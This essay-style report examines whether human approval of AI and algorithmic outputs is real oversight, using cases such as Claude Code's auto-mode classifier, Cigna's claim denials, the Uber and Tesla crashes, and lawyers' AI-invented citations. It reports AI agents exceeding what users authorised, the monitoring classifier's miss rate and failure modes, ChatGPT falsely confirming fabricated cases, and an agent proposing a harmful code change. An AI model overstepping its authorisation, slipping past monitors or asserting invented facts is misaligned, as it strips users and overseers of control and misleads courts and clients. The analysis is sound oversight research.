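Here the two modes are equally safe, and the difference arises only because the system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this happened, but Anthropic doesn't give the totals needed to rule it out. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have kept the prompts on. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode is no more dangerous than having users answer the prompts, but only weak evidence that it is more than twice as safe.

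### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Large organisations initially had to opt in. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

In Claude Code's auto mode, safe commands run without a prompt. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest rules that users had written to avoid prompts, so some of these users now have more checking than before.

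The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's March evaluation, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' everyday use.

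Some of the 52 cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people sometimes stop an agent. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who manually approves every action with care, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. By that standard, Marsh should keep reviewing the script that deletes customer records before it runs, but perhaps not every request the agent makes to open a file.

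The change also moves human review to a later stage. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents work in auto mode and engineers review the finished pull requests. Engineers can then judge a whole piece of work instead of a stream of commands, but their review can't undo a deletion that happened along the way. They also have more to review, because Anthropic reports that auto mode users in organisations produce about 25% more pull requests. That increase also gives the company a commercial reason to prefer auto mode.

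### Cigna's batch denials

Time records can reveal more about human review than approval rates do. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match, the system prepared a denial for a doctor to sign.

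The documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim, which leaves no time to open a patient's file. This estimate doesn't depend on how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds.

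Each patient nevertheless received a decision from an identified doctor. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, got a letter signed by a medical director. He appealed, lost, and then won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so the number of successful appeals can't show how many denials were wrong. The 1.2-second review time can't show it either, since a good list might be right about most claims without any doctor's help.

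Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims the company was entitled to refuse. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Reviewing each claim properly would therefore have cost more than paying it. If Cigna's doctors had had to read every file, the company would probably have kept paying for the test.

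Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company argued in court that the plaintiffs misunderstood how PxDx worked and when Cigna used it.

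### What courts and legislatures did about Cigna's method

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors had used the system to issue the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

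The ruling was narrower than that phrase suggests. At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' main allegations were true, so he made no finding about how Cigna reviewed claims. He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients couldn't challenge PxDx, because Cigna had produced unanswered evidence that the system hadn't handled their claims. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A doctor can rubber-stamp the results of a simple list as easily as those of a language model, so the dispute over the word has limited importance.

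The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and proposes March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the patients may sue on behalf of a larger group. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, using independent medical judgement. NFP, an insurance broker, reports that other states were considering bills of their own. Neither the California nor the Arizona law sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would still need records like those ProPublica obtained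 to tell whether an insurer had complied.

### Unemployment profiling in Poland

Clerks in Poland's employment offices could change a computer's decision but hardly ever did. From 2014, a clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a program, which assigned the person to one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the office could offer. People in the third profile, whom the program rated furthest from finding work, could get very little.

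Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) examined the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. According to official data, clerks changed fewer than 1% of the profiles. If at least 10% were wrong, clerks corrected fewer than one in ten of the errors. But nobody established the error rate, and "wrong" is hard to define because a profile is partly a judgement about how willing a person is to work.

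Critics of the system suggested that clerks lacked time to question the result, feared trouble with their supervisors, or believed the computer was more objective than they were. Only the last is automation bias, which training might reduce, but training won't help a clerk who expects trouble for disagreeing. The official figure may also miss some of the clerks' influence, because a clerk who wanted a different profile could steer the interview answers towards it without recording an override. Similarly, a retailer that counted only Marsh's formal rejections would miss the times she told the agent to try again before it submitted anything.

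Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have set out the data the government used for profiling. The government ended profiling the following year. The ruling concerned the data, so it did not decide whether the clerks' unused power to change a profile was a sufficient safeguard.

### Recruiters and low-scoring applicants

British employers appear to review some AI decisions carefully and others hardly at all. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), draws on evidence from more than 30 employers over ten months. Most of them believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, for which UK law gives applicants extra safeguards.

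The problem was mainly with rejections. The regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In one of its case studies, the software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them, so the software in effect makes the decision to reject.

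An overall approval rate would conceal this. If Marsh opened only the top 20 of 200 applications and disagreed with the tool about six of them, she would have overruled it on 30% of the applications she read. The log would still show 97% agreement, because it would count the 180 she didn't open as agreement.

Employers have a strong reason to work this way. In another of the regulator's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or nearly 21 weeks of full-time work. ICO's *Key findings* reports the same tension between efficiency and human involvement, which was most noticeable when employers rejected applicants.

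The employers took part voluntarily, and the regulator stresses that it did not conduct an audit or investigation. It looked at their procedures but not at whether good candidates lost out, and it doesn't report how many employers had the problem. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident of their practices than average, so practices elsewhere may be worse. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the regulator also wrote to 16 organisations it believed were using automated decisions in recruitment, and that they committed to improve.

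### What organisations report about their own oversight

Surveys reach far more organisations than audits do, but they record what managers believe or are willing to report. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms, AI vendors and regulators between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News Switzerland. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a UK government survey that asked organisations that use AI whether they check its output.

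| Who answered | What they reported on | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 143 AI vendors (Cambridge) | The most advanced level of autonomy their products allow | AI recommends, human decides: 21%; AI acts, human approves: 29%; AI acts, human can intervene: 26%; fully autonomous: 24% |
| 338 financial firms (Cambridge) | How prepared their workforce is for AI | Highly: 10%; moderately: 51%; limited: 34%; not prepared: 5% |
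| UK organisations that use AI (government survey) | Human checks on AI output | Some checking: 84%; significant checking: 67%; no oversight: 2% |

Half of the vendors sell something that can act without a person's prior consent, but financial firms may not use it that way. A bank can buy a fully autonomous product and still require an analyst to approve every action, or use it only for trivial tasks. In a 2024 Bank of England survey that the UK regulator cites, only 2% of financial firms' uses of automated decision-making were fully autonomous. The two results are compatible because the survey covered what British firms reported doing more than a year earlier, not what vendors sell.

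The question about preparedness comes closest to measuring whether reviewers have the training they need, although it covers the whole workforce and relies on the firm's own opinion. Only 4% of traditional financial institutions called their staff highly prepared, compared with 14% of newer financial technology companies. Firms, which are closer to the reviews, were more worried than regulators about losing human oversight, with 55% of firms and 42% of regulators naming it among the main risks.

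The British figure of 84% is reassuring only if the checks were thorough, and the survey didn't ask how long a check took or what share of outputs the checker rejected. Cigna could have truthfully answered that a doctor signed every PxDx denial, and the employers who spoke to the regulator could have reported that a manager saw every score.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. In another government survey, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. The regulator's impact assessment suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But its recruitment report, from the same month, found that the human involvement employers claimed was mostly absent. If other industries make the same mistake, the 1% is too low, and many people don't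 know they received an automated decision that they are entitled to contest.

A more useful survey would ask each organisation for records of how many AI outputs its reviewers received last month, how long they spent on each, how many they rejected, and how many of the approved ones later proved wrong. Many organisations could probably get the first three figures from their existing logs, but someone would have to recheck the approved work to find the fourth.

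## Case reports on who was held responsible

Logs and surveys seldom record what happened to a reviewer who let a harmful output through. Suppose Helen Marsh approves the script that merges a father's record with his son's, and the son loses his account and sues. The retailer could blame Marsh, the company that built the agent, or the manager who sent her 300 scripts a day. Accident investigations and court judgments show how people have divided the blame in real cases.

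### Two ideas about blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named one bad way of dividing responsibility. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she could barely control. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators believed there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps, which turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they inferred its level from a tank that stayed full. Early headlines blamed human error. Certification rules can also place the blame on the human operator. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over,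 so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven describe what must be in place before an accident for somebody to be fairly answerable after it. Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or operates a system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Nobody meets the condition if the programmers know a system's limits but assume that its users are responsible for what it does, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

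The usual reply to worries about crumple zones is that nobody answers for harm unless a person is named. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls such situations responsibility gaps. Dozens of people may have built, bought, configured and run a system, and each can blame the others. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because society can't hold machines accountable in a way that serves justice. But the reply doesn't show that the named person should be the one closest to the machine. The retailer could instead name the manager who set Marsh's workload. A company can also answer for harm without naming any employee, although somebody still has to explain what happened.

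### What the Uber driver could have done

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was on the loop, meaning that the car drove itself unless she intervened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

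| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects Herzberg, 350 feet ahead, but doesn't recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 2.5 | Volvo's own collision warning, which Uber had disabled, would have sounded |
| About 2 | The last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
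| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic braking, also disabled, would have started |
| 1.2 | Uber's system determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for a second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

Streetlights lit Herzberg's path and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

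Her explanation of what she was looking at changed. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no activity, and records showed that her account was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's way of communicating with its drivers may have contributed to the distraction, though in each of these accounts she wasn't watching the road.

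Vasquez therefore doesn't quite fit Elish's description. She had a clear view, a brake pedal and enough time to use it. If she started the stream, her responsibility comes from that earlier choice, like the drunk driver's.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, sees Vasquez's behaviour as an example of how attention fades when a person watches a reliable system. The timing suggests that this is not a full explanation. The stream began before the car reached a public road, and the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg. Bainbridge thought people could keep up visual attention for half an hour. But Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the car in control, and she may have learned from those trips that nothing would happen if she looked away.

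### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber's engineers and managers had made several choices that made safety depend more on Vasquez's attention. The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them. It kept switching its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Once the system recognised an emergency, it waited a second in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. If the maximum braking it was allowed could no longer prevent a collision, it wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

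Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy also found that the standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down substantially.

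About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The remaining driver had to watch the road and enter notes on a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's 16 supervisors in Tempe were responsible for 254 drivers. The company had never reprimanded Vasquez and had given her a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Reviewing a few hours of video might have shown Uber that its safeguard wasn't working.

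When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Vasquez had no power to order any of these changes, and Uber could have made them before the crash.

It is harder to say whether anyone at Uber met the tracing condition, because many people at a company can each understand part of a system without anyone being able to judge the whole. Engineers were in a position to know that the software ignored jaywalkers, and drivers knew that they had to take over if it failed. The head of operations was responsible for judging the combined risk, but had no background in safety management and had taken on the safety manager's duties as an extra task.

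The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency. The agency doesn't assign fault, so this ordering doesn't rank blame. US law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### How the criminal cases ended

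The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked the attorney of a neighbouring county to review the case. In March 2019 the attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The attorney returned the question of other charges to the local office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the collision probably didn't show the scene accurately.

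Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That wasn't quite accurate, because Uber had also given her the tablet, but the data showed that it hadn't distracted her.

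Uber settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its test cars from Arizona, where the governor had barred it from further testing, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Htin calls her a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for a flawed design. That description fits the criminal outcome better than the investigation, which detailed Uber's failings. Without Polk's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the prosecutors thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that they couldn't prove a crime.

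### A Florida jury divides the fault

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the responsibility, which a criminal court can't do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

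McGee settled their claims against him separately. A jury returned its verdict in the case against Tesla, *Benavides v. Tesla*, on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks this share down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

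McGee had as much chance to look at the road as Vasquez did, and the jury gave him most of the blame. But it still held Tesla partly responsible, despite the driver's duty to pay attention. Tesla had long emphasised that duty. Elish recounts that in 2015 the company proposed having drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, and that Elon Musk said drivers could not yet abdicate responsibility. Signing off on a lane change is a kind of approval, and the verdict suggests that a manufacturer can't always transfer its responsibility to a driver by getting his approval.

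The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Several outside groups filed briefs for Tesla on 9 July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, particularly since the jury found McGee primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's own share,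 the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief objects that the verdict would make manufacturers liable for leaving out safety features that aren't standard in the industry.

If the court strikes out only the punitive damages, the division of fault will stand and Tesla will still owe $42.6 million. If it finds that Tesla wasn't liable at all, McGee will be the only one legally responsible.

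The Arizona court in the Uber case had to decide only what Vasquez had done, while the Florida jury had to weigh a driver's responsibility against a company's. The contrast between the cases therefore doesn't show that attitudes changed between 2018 and 2025. Prosecutors have also charged a driver in a Tesla case. NHPR reports that in 2022 a motorist whose car had killed two people in California while on Autopilot faced charges of vehicular manslaughter.

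The Florida verdict gives the retailer a reason not to count on Marsh as protection against lawsuits. She could offer more protection under different legislation. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that a European proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. The exclusion would have given companies an incentive to say a system had a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. A customer with a claim would then have been worse off because Marsh's name was on the approval.

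### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Vasquez and McGee had seconds to act, whereas a lawyer who signs a court filing usually has hours or days and can look up every case it cites. Court filings are therefore a better test of what happens when an approver has a fair chance to check the work.

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion or similar paper. By presenting it to the court, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. She certifies on the same basis that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after further investigation. She can lose the argument without breaking the rule, but she breaks it if she made no reasonable attempt to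 find out whether the argument had any support.

In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* that a judge could use Rule 11 to penalise only the individual who signed a court filing, not the law firm, because the signer had a personal responsibility that could not be delegated. Since a 1993 amendment, a firm must normally share responsibility for violations by its partners, associates and employees. The court still has a named person to question, and the firm, which controls deadlines and staffing, also has a reason to make checking possible.

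### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyer Steven Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers that Schwartz wrote. In March 2023 LoDuca filed a brief citing several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had got them from ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it answered yes.

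LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. He read the brief for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the decisions, and the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce them. The two men submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the false opinions.

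Castel had raised the question of penalties himself, and a judge in his circuit who does so generally has to find bad faith, which is more than carelessness. He held that a poor inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but that signing without any inquiry was bad faith, especially as LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. This reasoning distinguishes a reviewer who checks the work and misses an error from one who approves it without checking. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He also indicated that the lawyers would have been in a much better position if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

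### Signing work that others prepared

In three cases from 2025, one lawyer brought in the false citations and others let them through. The courts penalised different people each time.

| Case | Who introduced the citations | Who failed to check them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming | Rudwin Ayala, with his firm's own AI tool | Michael Morgan and Taly Goody, whose signatures were on the motions | $3,000 for Ayala, who also lost permission to appear in the case; $1,000 each for Morgan and Goody |
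| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California | A lawyer at the firm Ellis George, with several AI tools | Lawyers at K&L Gates, who put his outline into a brief | $31,100 for the two firms together; nothing for individuals |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama | Matthew Reeves of Butler Snow, with ChatGPT | William Cranford, who drafted the motions, and William Lunsford, who led their practice group | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar for all three; nothing for the firm |

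In *Wadsworth*, eight of the nine cases cited in the motions were fake. Morgan and Goody had no part in writing the motions and hadn't read them, but the judge fined them because a lawyer can't delegate the duty that comes with signing. Their fines were smaller than Ayala's, which seems fair, since he introduced the errors and they only failed to stop them. They could have refused to sign until they had read the motions.

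In *Lacey*, a lawyer at Ellis George didn't tell his colleagues at K&L Gates that he had used AI for his outline, and they didn't ask or check. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute for the court, was at first inclined to accept the brief's argument and discovered the problem only when he tried to read the cases it cited. He decided that the firms should pay, which makes sense because the fault lay in how they passed work to each other and no single person had checked the whole.

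In *Johnson*, by contrast, the judge held that the firm, Butler Snow, had acted reasonably because it had warned its lawyers about AI and required approval to use it for research. But she punished Lunsford, a supervisor whose name was on the motions, along with the two men who had prepared them. She also doubted that fines and embarrassment were working, given how many similar cases there already were.

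A rough calculation supports her. Checking nine citations at five minutes each takes 45 minutes, which costs $750 if the partner's time is worth $1,000 an hour. If one brief in 100 contains an invented case and is always caught, a $1,000 fine adds only $10 to the expected cost of signing without checking. A partner who thought only about the fine would never check. Suspension or losing a client would cost far more, so removing lawyers from a case and reporting them to the bar are probably stronger deterrents. A partner can also have a junior colleague look up the cases for much less than $750.

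False citations have continued to appear. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, listed more than 1,000 court decisions worldwide by spring 2026. The number of people using AI for legal work was also growing, so the increase doesn't prove that penalties fail. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves and have no professional licence to lose.

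### Deloitte's refund

Consultants don't sign their reports under anything like Rule 11, so the consequences of a bad report depend mostly on the client. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review covered the computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

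Deloitte answered for this failure as an organisation, which counts against the claim that nobody is held responsible unless a person is named. But a partial refund only settles the matter between Deloitte and its client. The public can't learn from it who approved the report, what that person checked or how much of the analysis depended on the invented sources. A named approver could have been asked these questions, and would have had to account for the errors even if the department had been content with the report.

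### Who could have checked

The five conditions for a real approval separate these cases better than the size of the penalties does.

| Condition | Uber's test driver | Tesla's customer | Lawyers who signed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Three weeks of training, then refresher classes | An ordinary driver | Licensed lawyers |
| Information | A clear view of the road, but little warning from the car | A view of the road, if he had looked up | The brief and access to legal research |
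| Time | Two to four seconds, after long periods when nothing happened | A few seconds | Usually hours or days |
| Power to refuse | Steering wheel and brake | Steering wheel and brake | Could withhold the signature |
| Protection from penalty | A memo promised no discipline for going home tired | No employer involved | Depended on the firm |

The lawyers had the least excuse, because they had what they needed to catch the error. An invented case is among the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone who searches for it will find nothing, and searching takes no special understanding of AI. The lawyers rubber-stamped the work, more because they trusted a colleague than because they trusted the software. LoDuca didn't defer to ChatGPT, since he didn't know that Schwartz had used it. The old habit of reading a case before citing it would have helped him more than rules about AI.

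The Cigna doctors are at the other end, averaging 1.2 seconds per denial. Punishing one of them for missing an error would make that doctor a crumple zone in Elish's sense. In the larger of Amazon's March outages, the change reportedly skipped the approval process, so there was no approver to blame.

Vasquez falls between the two. She could have looked at the road at any given moment, but it is less realistic to expect a person to keep watching it throughout every shift, for months, when she almost never has to intervene. A sensible standard would hold her responsible for watching television and Uber responsible for relying on one unsupervised person's attention, but the Arizona prosecutors held only Vasquez responsible.

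Protection from penalty is the hardest condition to judge from outside. According to Htin, social workers who use risk scores to make decisions about children or housing are blamed for ignoring the data if they override a score and a tragedy follows, but are also blamed if they follow a score that proves discriminatory. Marsh could be in the same position. The retailer could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand to judge her decisions by what she could have known and checked at the time, not by how they turned out.

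Htin goes further and argues that a law requiring checks that people can't reliably perform makes a breach of duty inevitable. The argument is persuasive for a tumour pattern that only the software can detect. It doesn't excuse a lawyer who failed to look up a case, and it wouldn't excuse Marsh if the conflicting dates of birth were on her screen.

### Which cases become public

Case reports almost always begin with a failure. If Marsh stops 12 of 20 harmful scripts, only the other eight can cause damage that leads to a lawsuit or a news story. Someone who studied only those eight would conclude that she never catches anything. Similarly, a thousand court decisions about invented citations can't show what share of lawyers check their filings, because courts don't write about lawyers who find a false case and delete it before filing.

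Successful refusals sometimes become known. In 2026 a human reviewer at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, refused a harmful code change that an AI agent had proposed.

The failures that become public are also unusual. Invented citations are easy to prove, and an opposing lawyer is paid to look for them. A subtle misdescription of a real case is harder to spot, and no opponent reads most AI output. If the retailer's customers never discuss their problems with each other, a hundred wrongly merged records might go unnoticed for years.

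Publicity can also influence who gets the blame. Elish observes that crumple zones tend to form just after a widely reported accident. Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software errors gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The press blamed the computer rather than the technician operating it.

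Lawsuits are also biased towards defendants who can pay. The Florida trial was about Tesla partly because McGee had already settled. An employee who accepts a warning or loses her job over an approval will seldom appear in a judgment, so published cases can't show how often organisations blame their approvers unfairly.
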